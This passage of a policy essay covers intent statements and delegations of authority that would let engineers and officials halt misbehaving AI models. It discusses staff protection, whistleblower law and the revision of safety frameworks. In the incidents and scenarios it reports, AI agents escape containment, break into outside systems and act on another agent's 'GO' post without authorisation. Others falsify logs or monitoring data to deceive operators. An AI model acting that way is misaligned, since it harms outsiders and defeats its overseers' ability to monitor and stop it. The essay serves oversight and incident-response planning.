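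In a second sample, the incident commander signs and dates the line "I accept this delegation". The signature is useful because it gives the commander a chance to object before accepting. An engineer who finds the words "serious harm" too vague should have the same chance before joining the night rota. But a company could use the signature to shift blame onto the engineer, so the signature should confirm only that the engineer has read and understood the text.

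The leader's intent letter is a separate, optional document. The template would be a poor model for two engineers in a hurry, because it is several pages long and covers daily meetings, fire retardant, vehicle washing to stop weeds from spreading, and places for trainees. A newer one-page form, also called the National Interagency Fire Center's *Delegation of Authority*, does not mention an intent letter. An incident commander evidently needs the delegation to take over a fire, but not the letter.

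Even so, administrators put some of their intent into the delegation. In the older guide's sample letter, the administrator tells the team that it may risk property and natural resources but never the safety of firefighters. A developer could tell its team that it may risk training runs but never the safety of people outside the company. The letter also names two officials who represent the administrator during absences, and it lets the team spend up to 10% above a set limit if the fire stays within the planned boundary. A developer could state how much computing time an engineer may give up without asking.

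The guide warns against vague wording, because an agency cannot hold a team to intentions it failed to write down, and against too many restrictions, because they keep the team from responding when the fire changes. None of these letters includes a promise to back an incident commander who makes an honest mistake, so a developer would have to add one.

### Candidates at a developer

A promise not to punish false alarms works only if staff believe it. Without such a promise, the purely self-interested engineer in the coding-model example halts only when the probability of real danger exceeds 20%. If the engineer thinks leaders are 50% likely to keep their promise, that threshold falls to 11%, and at 90% it falls to about 2.4%. The company would want a halt at 0.4%, but the engineer would have to be more than 98% sure that leaders would keep their promise to halt at that level.

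| Signer | Authority | Conflict of interest | Would staff trust the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Runs the company and can let staff halt a run | Answers for revenue and launch dates | Probably, while the same person is in charge |
| Board | Can overrule or replace the chief executive | Has duties to investors, which differ between companies | Partly, since it outlasts a chief executive but is remote from staff |
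| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends measures to leaders | Company leaders appoint it | They might trust its motives but not its power |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects some of the directors | Little, since trustees have no financial stake by design | As a witness more than as a protector |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes directors, and its safety committee can order changes | Owns a large stake in the company | As a place to appeal, if it acts quickly |

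The chief executive has the largest conflict of interest but is still the best person to sign the intent itself. Staff want to know whether the chief executive will be angry about a lost training run, and nobody else can tell them. The chief executive can also stop a manager from firing the engineer responsible for the loss the next day. A head of safety might write a more cautious statement, but staff would reasonably wonder whether the chief executive agreed with it.

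The board should approve the delegation of authority and the promise of protection, because its decision binds the next chief executive unless the board reverses it, and it can discipline one who breaks the promise. But the board would be a weak sole signer. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, yet he returned as chief executive within days. Directors also rarely know enough about the systems to write a useful paragraph for the people who run them.

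Safety committees vary widely in their powers. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and can order a halt, so its signature would carry more weight than it would have in 2024. But the Foundation has its own conflict of interest, because the money it can give away depends heavily on OpenAI's share price.

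Anthropic's trust is more financially independent, but it has no published power to halt a run or prevent a dismissal. The trustees could keep a copy of the statement and hear from staff who think the company has broken it. They could then use their votes on directors. That would be too slow to save one engineer's job, but it might make leaders more careful.

### Candidates in a government

U.S. continuity planners distinguish between losing a leader and being unable to reach one. An order of succession sets who takes over when an official dies, resigns or cannot serve. A delegation of authority lets the holder of another post use specified powers temporarily, and it should state when those powers begin and end. If an AI crisis happens on a Sunday night, the delegation is usually more relevant because the absent official is probably just out of reach, asleep or on a plane.

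If a president dies, the vice president takes over. Next in line are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then members of the cabinet. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets a president transfer power to the vice president by letter, as presidents have done before medical procedures, and lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. These rules don't give a duty officer new powers just because the president has missed a call.

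Presidents can delegate many of their statutory powers to Senate-confirmed officials, but normally must do so in writing and publish the delegation in the Federal Register. A night-shift official almost never holds a Senate-confirmed post, so they would need a further delegation from the agency head, where the law allows one.

A head of government should decide how to rank national advantage against safety, because no minister can settle that for the others. But the leader may have promised voters that the country will win the AI race, and may be out of office within months. Ministers control particular legal powers, but each would tend to favour their own department's aims, such as defence or consumer protection. An agency head is closer to the duty desk and can give it specific powers, but cannot commit other agencies. Career officials often stay through a change of government and know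 what has gone wrong before. They can draft the statement and accept it, but can't promise that a future minister will honour it.

A government would therefore do best with a short statement from its head and separate delegations of authority from the heads of the agencies that have to act. Nobody can delegate a power they don't have, which is also the wildfire guide's rule about land. If no law allows the government to switch off a private company's model, a president can't create that power by signing an intent statement.

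### A joint signature

A developer and a government could sign the same statement to settle some practical questions in advance, such as whom engineers should call, whether officials will accept a warning before the company's lawyers have reviewed it, and when responsibility passes from one party to the other. The government could also promise not to treat an early warning as an admission of fault, which would give engineers less reason to delay.

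The wildfire forms have room for several administrators' signatures, which makes sense when a fire crosses a boundary. Each administrator has authority over some of the land, and they all delegate that authority to one incident commander. A regulator, however, is supposed to supervise the developer. If an agreed response went badly, the developer could point to the minister's signature, and the regulator might hesitate to investigate a plan it had approved.

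The engineer could also get conflicting orders. Suppose the company wants to keep a model running for hospitals and the government wants it off. If the joint text doesn't specify who decides, the engineer has to choose which one to obey. A joint text might also make foreign customers suspect that the developer answers to its government in other ways.

Two separate statements would avoid most of these problems. Each organisation would sign for its own staff, and both would sign a short annex with the contact details, the handover conditions and the name of whoever decides when they disagree.

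### Publishing the promise

Unlike triggers and contact details, the promise to protect staff could safely be public, and a public promise is harder to break. But California's penalties for broken commitments would give lawyers a reason to weaken the wording of a public promise, so a strong private one may help staff more.

If the text stays private, each member of the duty staff should have a signed copy that they may show to their own lawyer or a regulator. An engineer who is fired and loses access to the company's network that day can't use a document stored there as proof.

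### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. None of them is known to have halted anything. Their case matters here because the two sides disagree about what the company had allowed its staff to do.

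OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

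The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Their accounts differ in the details:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Korbak says OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, which was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
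- Wang says the company's reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received that access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says Balesni checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

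The researchers also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be true if the general rules on confidential information were clear but nobody had written down how they applied to METR. The two sides may also disagree about the facts, since OpenAI says it found more than the researchers have disclosed. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details.

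A signed delegation might have prevented part of the dispute by listing what Korbak could share with METR, until what date, and whom to ask when in doubt. OpenAI could then have identified a limit that Korbak had crossed, or Korbak could have shown that none existed. A delegation would have helped much less in Wang's case, which depends on what happened in an inbox.

Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a similar dispute in 2024. According to *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason for his dismissal was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But Aschenbrenner says the company explained that it fired him rather than warning him because of a memo about security. This is also one side's account.

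The October dismissals could make a promise of protection harder to believe even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak describes meeting with the head of safety, then being escorted out by a security guard who took Korbak's badge. An engineer who hears about this and can't find out what the three researchers did wrong may decide that asking permission is always safer. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would be useful whichever side is right.

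### What whistleblower law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that these laws don't help much when a dangerous activity is still legal. When they wrote in August, Congress was considering federal protection for AI workers.

California's SB 53 goes further. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information, and must disclose it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, one of their managers, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem.

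The two engineers with the escaped agents would get only limited help from this:

| What an engineer does | Protected by this part of SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Tells a manager that the agents could cause a catastrophe | Yes, for a covered employee with reasonable cause |
| Tells the attorney general or a federal authority the same | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Warns the hospital-records firm | No, because the firm is not a listed recipient |
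| Sends evidence to an outside evaluator such as METR | No, for the same reason |
| Halts the run | No, because a halt is not a disclosure |

The conditions also exclude many people and incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A security engineer would probably qualify, but someone who keeps the training cluster running might not. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, outside evaluators have no protection, and a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or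 $1 billion in damage.

Lawyers disagree about what a mistreated employee could recover under the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advised employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. A successful plaintiff can at least recover attorney's fees. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Their officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of the reports, except any that accuse them. A board that had promised to protect staff could use the summaries to check whether managers were keeping the promise.

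### What a signed promise could add

A company can promise more than the law requires. It could protect halts and private warnings as well as disclosures, include contractors, and cover incidents far below the 50-death threshold. It could also state, "We will not punish anyone who acts on this statement in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false."

The promise should cover employees' shares as well as their jobs. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. An engineer might well fear losing that much money more than losing the job.

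A company could still get around the promise by dismissing someone for another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a colleague, which the executive denies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. But no company can promise never to dismiss anyone who has once halted a run, because some of those people will later commit real misconduct. The fairest compromise is probably to require that, for a year after someone acts on the statement, the company give written reasons before dismissing them and get the agreement of a reviewer whom the chief executive can't remove. The Foundation's safety committee could appoint that reviewer at OpenAI, and the trust could do so at Anthropic.

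The promise would be stronger in the employment contract than in a policy document, because American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason and can rewrite their policies. Even then, enforcing it in court would take far longer than most engineers could comfortably go without pay. Engineers will probably judge the promise mainly by what happens to the first colleague who halts something expensive unnecessarily.

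## Keeping a statement current

Suppose a chief executive signs an intent statement in January, and everyone on the night rota reads it. By July, two people on its call list have left the company, a new model can break into other firms' networks, and several hospitals have started to rely on an older model. The statement's purpose is probably still right, but an engineer who tries to call those two people and can't reach them may doubt the rest of it.

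### How fast each part ages

A company's purpose changes slowly. Since 2023, Anthropic has presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to manage catastrophic risk, though it has changed what it promises to give up to do so. Priorities and limits need review whenever a model gains a new ability or people start to depend on it. The legal parts can go out of date as soon as a legislature amends a statute or a court reinterprets one.

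The names in a statement go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems. A call list from that spring could have included all four.

News about current work goes out of date fastest. For example, OpenAI restarted what was apparently its largest training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Staff should look up that kind of information in a live system.

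| Part | What makes it out of date | When to check it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New leaders or a new corporate structure | Yearly | Chief executive and board |
| Priorities and limits | New abilities, new uses, incidents | After each such event | Chief executive and board |
| Legal duties | Amendments and court rulings | Yearly, and when the law changes | Lawyers |
| Names and channels | Departures, new phones, new software | Monthly | The duty desk |

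### Why the names belong in an annex

If the parts of a document change independently at average rates of λ₁, λ₂ and so on per year, the chance that all of it is still right after t years is:

e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

Each detail that can change makes the statement go out of date sooner, because the rates of change add up. Suppose a statement lists 20 contacts, and each one changes on average every two years. The chance that the whole list is still right is 43% after one month and 8% after three. A short page of purpose and priorities that changes on average every two years would have an 88% chance of still being right after three months.

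If the company's priorities and its contact details are in one document, the chief executive has to re-sign it every month or let somebody else edit it. The chief executive would soon stop reading it, and staff would stop noticing which lines had changed. If the contact details are in a separate annex, the duty desk can correct a phone number the same afternoon.

Splitting the text creates a risk that someone could change the priorities by redefining a word in the annex. If the annex defined "serious harm" as more than 50 deaths, the engineers could no longer treat the break-in at the records firm as serious. Definitions that determine when staff act should therefore stay in the signed statement.

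### Nine versions in under three years

The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version since the first, so it gives a rough measure of how fast AI safety documents change.

| Version | Effective | Days since the last version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | More flexible tests and safeguards |
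| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may approve outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
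| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again |

Anthropic's first eight versions lasted about four months each on average, but the five versions of 2026 took effect within 134 days. The pace then slowed, and Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the current version on December 2. Before 2026, Anthropic's pace wasn't unusual. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's third version in September 2025, when Anthropic was on its fourth.

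A staff guide that quoted version 3.0 would have been four versions behind by July. Most of the revisions were narrow, and only 2.0 and 3.0, released 16 months apart, changed the whole approach. A company that kept its general aims separate from its thresholds might therefore have had to reissue the aims only twice.

### OpenAI's 2023 framework

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The article noted that most of the framework's text dated back to 2023. Constantin reported that OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In its own post, OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness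 Framework".

The old text still had some use, since its threshold for critical hacking ability prompted the Astra pause. But OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had left the models that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it underestimated what they could do. An intent statement could fail in the same way if it relied on a wrong assumption about which models are dangerous, such as that only released models can hurt outsiders.

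### How American officials revise emergency orders

Since the Eisenhower administration, American officials have kept presidential emergency action documents ready. These are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as a foreseen emergency begins. The text of every one is still secret, but the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, obtained more than 500 pages about their revision under George W. Bush and described them in *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022).

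Officials reviewed the presidential emergency action documents in 2004, 2006 and 2008. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *PEADs (Presidential Emergency Action Documents)* (2022) includes the White House memo of May 27, 2004 on the first review. The Federal Emergency Management Agency led that review, the Justice Department checked that the drafts were legally sound, and each agency named a contact. Most of the names were in an attachment dated the day before the memo. The review was slow even though the memo called it "urgent and compelling". Almost four months later, agencies still had more than a dozen documents to submit, and one document was in dispute.

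The reviewers asked what effect a signature has, whether different situations need different documents, and how national "defense" differs from national "security". These questions would also apply to an intent statement.

The law also changed during the review. In June 2008 the Justice Department was still revising one document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion, which the Brennan Center believes was the ruling that let Guantanamo prisoners challenge their detention in court. The department closed the review with a letter, included in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Completed Presidential Emergency Action Documents Project* (2022), that approved the drafts only "as to form and general legality". It expected to check each document again, in the actual circumstances, before a president issued it. A government could add a second check like this to its riskier permissions if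 a lawyer is on call, but it would take too long for an engineer pausing a test.

Old copies were another problem. A distribution list in George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Continuity Emergency Documents* (2022) has one column for extra copies requested in 2006 and another for a binder from 1989, so some offices were probably still holding 17-year-old binders. The list also marks holders who had left their agency. For one operations centre, it appears to give the officer on shift duty rather than a named person, which helps a call list stay accurate for longer. Britain destroys its prime ministers' old letters to submarine captains. A company should also collect old copies of its statement, but keep one so that it can later show what staff had been told.

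The American reviews had a weakness that a company could easily repeat. Officials added eight documents, for a total of 56, and apparently withdrew none. Reviewers asked to update a text tend to add to it, so at each review they should also consider what to cut.

A text can also come to cover more without anyone editing it. At least one of the documents relied on a wartime law that lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication". The Brennan Center notes that this once meant telephones and telegrams, but a president might now read it to cover the internet. Permission to "shut off any model" could likewise come to cover models that hospitals have since begun to depend on.

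### Ways to force a renewal

| Rule | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Slow changes that nobody noticed | Leaders may renew without reading |
| Yearly legal review | Amended laws and new rulings | Can come months late, and lawyers may miss technical changes |
| Reissue when a leader changes | New priorities at the top | Misses a leader who changes their mind |
| Revision after set events | New abilities, new uses and incidents | Somebody has to recognise the event |

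An expiry date can turn into a formality. A U.S. national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet the one declared after the September 11 attacks was still in effect in May 2022, after about 20 renewals, according to the Brennan Center. A yearly legal review takes little extra work, since California's SB 53 already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

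The events of 2026 favour the last rule in the table. If OpenAI had signed a statement in January with a one-year expiry, the text could have gone unrevised through the Hugging Face attack, the Astra findings and the September escape. A rule calling for a review after every serious incident or critical new ability would have led to three reviews in about nine weeks, which is manageable if a review can take an hour and end with no change. A yearly expiry is still worth having as a backstop, because that trigger would not have helped in May, when a team saw an agent using the message board and nobody treated it as an incident.

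A new chief executive should sign or replace the statement within about a week, and the existing one should apply until then. If statements lapsed when a leader left, any statement OpenAI had would have lapsed in November 2023, during a week when its staff were unsure who was in charge.

### If the statement expires in mid-crisis

An intent statement should still apply to an incident that began before the statement expired. Under the wartime communications law, the president's powers over wire networks end at most six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress chooses. An intent statement could likewise stay in force until the incident is over or a leader on the call list replaces it. Because incidents can last a long time, that leader should have to confirm or replace the text within perhaps three days of taking over.

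If a new version arrives during the incident, staff should check it with the leaders' one-time codes before following it. The promise of protection should still cover anyone who acted on the old version before the change.

It is harder to know what should apply if the statement lapsed in March, nobody noticed, and the incident starts in May. Ignoring the text would leave staff without guidance, but the company may no longer mean all of it. The best compromise is probably to keep the limits and the permission to pause runs and warn victims. Shutting off a service that hospitals use would need a leader's approval unless the model itself was endangering people. A company can mostly avoid the problem by sending the chief executive a reminder a month before the expiry date.

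### Revision as a way to weaken a promise

Frequent revisions give leaders frequent chances to weaken a statement, perhaps a week before an expensive launch. The published frameworks give some grounds for this worry. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explained that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In 2025, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion from its framework to other policies (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

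Both companies gave plausible reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those reasons were sound or merely convenient. Either way, the companies face commercial pressure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long the companies' safety efforts last and how robust they are.

The argument for revising a statement is that an outdated text misleads the people who have to act on it. If leaders no longer intend to keep a promise, leaving it in the text won't bind them in a crisis, and the engineer who relies on it takes the risk. Revisions can also strengthen a policy, as when Anthropic gave its trust a say over outside reviewers in version 3.2. This argument seems right for duty staff, but it does little to reassure the public. Companies should therefore revise freely but make it harder to loosen a statement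 than to tighten it.

A change that tightens a limit could take effect as soon as the chief executive signs it, while one that loosens a limit could require a second approver and a 30-day wait. Leaders could also agree never to loosen any limit during an open incident. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This is a reasonable model, although the trust can't block a change. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes another useful check. Before relaxing its requirements because of a rival, the company must confirm that the risk landscape has really changed and that relaxing them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

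A public change log makes weakening easier to see, especially if readers can compare the new text with the first version as well as the previous one. If each of five revisions accepts 20% more risk than the one before, none of them looks alarming, but the last accepts about two and a half times the original risk. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page offered marked-up comparisons for several small updates but for neither of the two rewrites. A marked-up rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a list of old promises next to new ones would be more useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes close to this for the company's safety goals. It keeps the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or changed.

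If a statement is private, the company could show the full text to an outside reviewer and publish only the date of each change and whether it loosened or tightened the statement. The American emergency documents lack even outside review, since the Brennan Center found no evidence that Congress had seen them.

### Rehearsal as a test of the wording

An up-to-date statement can still mislead if staff read it differently from its author. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers noticed that its threshold of doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI abilities were improving twice as fast or only that researchers were getting twice as much done. Anthropic had meant the first, and clarified this five weeks later in version 3.1. It revised the threshold again in version 3.4, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

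A rehearsal can expose ambiguity in the statement before a real crisis. Someone who did not write the statement invents an incident, and the chief executive writes down what staff should do and which outcomes would be unacceptable. Duty staff then get the same incident without warning. They have ten minutes to answer the same questions separately, and they note which words in the statement they relied on. The exercise is close to Shattuck's experiment with army officers, but its aim is to correct the text.

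Suppose that under the statement, staff must protect "outsiders" first, and that in an exercise, AI agents have broken into a cloud company that rents servers to the developer. The chief executive counts the cloud company as an outsider, but seven of ten engineers treat it as part of their own systems and don't warn it. Replacing "outsiders" with "anyone who does not work here" would be clearer. If the engineers understood the word but feared for their jobs, new wording won't help, and leaders should review the promise to protect staff. If they wanted to send a warning but didn't know whom to call, the annex needs to make that clear. If two executives give different answers, the company has to settle its priorities before editing the statement.

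A test with only a few participants may miss a confusing phrase. If one in five staff would misread the phrase, there is a 33% chance that five participants would all read it correctly, but only a 4% chance that 14 would. If the company rewords the phrase, it should test the new wording on people who haven't seen the scenario, because the first group already knows the expected answer.

The chief executive should also answer an old scenario again every six months or so, without looking at the earlier answer. If the answer has changed and the statement hasn't, the statement is out of date even if it hasn't expired.

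## Two draft statements tested on hard cases

A company or government could rehearse a draft this way before anyone signs it. The two statements below are examples written for this exercise. No organisation has adopted either one, and both leave names, phone numbers and codes to an annex.

A developer's statement might read:

| Line | Text (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Use this when one of our models seems to be acting outside its permissions. Pause the job at once and page every listed leader. If none answers within 15 minutes, or people are in danger now, act on the lines below once a colleague has checked the evidence. |
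| Purpose | Keep our models from harming people anywhere. We accept losing the run, the revenue and the launch date, and we expect false alarms. |
| Priorities | First, stop serious harm to people. Second, warn those affected, so they can protect themselves. Third, secure the model's weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Fourth, save evidence, so we can repair the damage. |
| Limits | Never delete a model or accuse anyone publicly. Never restart anything on an order you cannot confirm. Shut off a model that hospitals use only if they have a fallback or it is endangering people. |
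| End state | Every copy we know of has stopped, those affected know, the evidence is safe, and a listed leader has taken over. |
| Signers | Chief executive, for these aims. Board, for your authority and our promise not to punish good-faith mistakes. |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027, or later if an incident is open. |

A government crisis team's statement might read:

| Line | Text (illustration) |
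|---|---|
| Trigger | Use this when a caller you have rung back on a listed number reports that an AI system is out of control. Page every listed official. If none answers within 15 minutes, act on the lines below once a second officer has checked the evidence. |
| Purpose | Protect people, here or abroad. We accept lost business, a short delay to our own AI industry, and false alarms. |
| Priorities | First, protect life. Second, keep hospitals, power, water and communications working, because lives depend on them. Third, establish the facts before blaming anyone. Fourth, stay in contact with other governments. |
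| Limits | Use only powers you hold in writing. Otherwise ask. Seek the narrowest step that would work. Never publicly accuse another state. Do not seek the shutdown of a site that hospitals use until they have moved to a backup, unless leaving it on would clearly endanger more people. |
| End state | The system is contained, essential services work, and a named official has accepted responsibility. |
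| Signers | Head of government, for these aims. Agency heads, for the powers they delegate separately. |
| Expiry | December 31, 2027, or later if an incident is open. |

### Hours before a launch

A developer has a major model launch scheduled for 9 a.m. At 2 a.m. that day, a monitor flags an internal copy of the model. The copy has logged in to a customer's servers and is changing files there. The chief executive is on a flight that lands at 10, and no other listed leader answers.

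| Line | What the engineers know | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pause the copy now, and wait 15 minutes before doing more unless people are in danger | Whether the copy is really outside its permissions |
| Purpose | Leaders would accept a missed launch | Whether that lets an engineer postpone one |
| Priorities | Warn the customer before spending time on evidence | How much to tell the customer |
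| Limits | Keep the model, however alarming it looks | Whether any hospital uses this copy |
| End state | Stay on the job until a leader takes over | Whether there are other copies |
| Signers | The chief executive and the board have both agreed to this | Whether to believe their promise |
| Expiry | The statement is in force | Nothing |

Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger has been met. If the customer once gave the developer that login for testing, one might argue that the model is using access the customer granted, and the other that nobody asked it to change those files. OpenAI's September escape raised a similar question. Kahn explains that the model got out through a DNS resolver, a service within its reach that translates website names into network addresses. Because the draft says "seems to be", the engineers can pause the copy before they settle the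 question of permissions.

They also have to make sure that the copy has stopped. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), a staff member acknowledged the September alert within three minutes, so a missed alert did not cause OpenAI's long delay. A better instruction would be "Pause the job and check that it has stopped."

The engineers could disagree more seriously about the launch. One might read "we accept losing the launch date" as permission to postpone it. Another might point out that the draft lets staff pause a job, and that a release scheduled for 9 isn't a job yet. On that reading, the copy would be off and the customer would know, but the company would still release the same model to the public an hour before the chief executive lands.

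If "pause the job at once" became "pause the job and any release of the same model at once", the launch would be off until a leader reinstated it. One false alarm on launch morning could then delay a product that thousands of people have prepared for, and someone who wanted to hurt the company would know when to cause one. The longer phrase is probably still better, because a postponed release can go ahead the next day, whereas a company cannot easily undo what a dangerous model does in its first hour with the public.

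The call list could matter more than either phrase. If the head of product is on the list and answers at 2:10, that person can take over and let the launch go ahead. Everyone would have followed the statement, but someone with a strong personal interest in launching on time would have made the decision. A developer could avoid this by listing only leaders who are not responsible for the launch.

### An order to restart

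A week later, the developer has halted a different model, which handles customer service for a large retailer. At 3 a.m. a message arrives from the chief executive's chat account: "Spoke to the client. False alarm. Restart by 3:20 or we lose the contract." The message has no one-time code, and the chief executive doesn't answer the phone.

The statement has not expired. Because the engineers cannot confirm the order, they leave the model off, as the limits require. The trigger calls for no further action on the model, which is already off, but they should page the other listed leaders about the message. They know from the purpose line that leaders accept losing revenue, so the threat to the contract is no reason to hurry. The priorities don't favour a restart either, because nobody is in danger while a shop's chat service is down.

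The end state is less helpful. A tired engineer could read the message as proof that "a listed leader has taken over" and treat the incident as closed. The limit would still forbid the restart, but the engineer might stop watching for other copies. The signers' line could also cause trouble if the order turns out to be real. The company has promised not to punish "good-faith mistakes", but an angry executive might call the refusal disobedience. The engineer could rightly answer that they were obeying a limit the chief executive had signed.

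A deadline is a good reason to be more suspicious. According to OpenAI, one of its agents held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems during the July attack because it had no authorisation. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. People may be harder to rush than that agent was, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) warns that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down, or show them falsified monitoring data. A dashboard that shows no problems would therefore not confirm the order either.

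Engineers could disagree about what "confirm" means. One might call the number in the chief executive's profile, hear a familiar voice and consider the order confirmed, while another might insist on the code. The draft also has a loophole, because it only forbids restarting on an unconfirmed *order*. An engineer who found the message persuasive could check the logs, decide that the alarm was false and restart the model on their own initiative without breaking the rule as written.

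Replacing "on an order you cannot confirm" with "without a one-time code from a listed leader" changes the decision for both the engineer who trusted the voice and the one who trusted the logs. Both now keep the model off. The stricter phrase will sometimes block a real order, for instance when the chief executive is on a flight and the code card is in checked luggage. If the flight lasts four more hours and the model earns $100,000 an hour, the company loses $400,000 by waiting. If obeying a forged order would cause $100 million in harm, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of forgery is above 0.4%.

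The word "anything" in the stricter phrase would prevent an engineer from bringing back an older, safe version of a model for a hospital that needed it. "Never restart a halted model without a code" would allow this, provided everyone agrees that an older version is a different model.

### A data centre that also serves hospitals

The government case is based on a scenario by Colgan and colleagues. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer doesn't control the machines, so it can't stop the agent.

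Suppose that at 4 a.m. the developer asks a government duty officer to have the whole data centre shut down. The centre also hosts the blood-test and records systems of three hospitals, and moving them to a backup would take six hours. The officer calls senior officials, but none answers.

| Line | What the officer knows | What the officer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ring the developer back on the listed number, then page the officials | Whether the agent is out of control, since the firm denies it |
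| Purpose | The firm's lost business is no reason to wait | Nothing |
| Priorities | Lives come before everything else | Which choice protects more of them |
| Limits | Ask for the narrowest step, and protect the hospitals | What "clearly" means |
| End state | Stopping the agent is not enough if the hospitals are down | Who can tell whether the agent has copies elsewhere |
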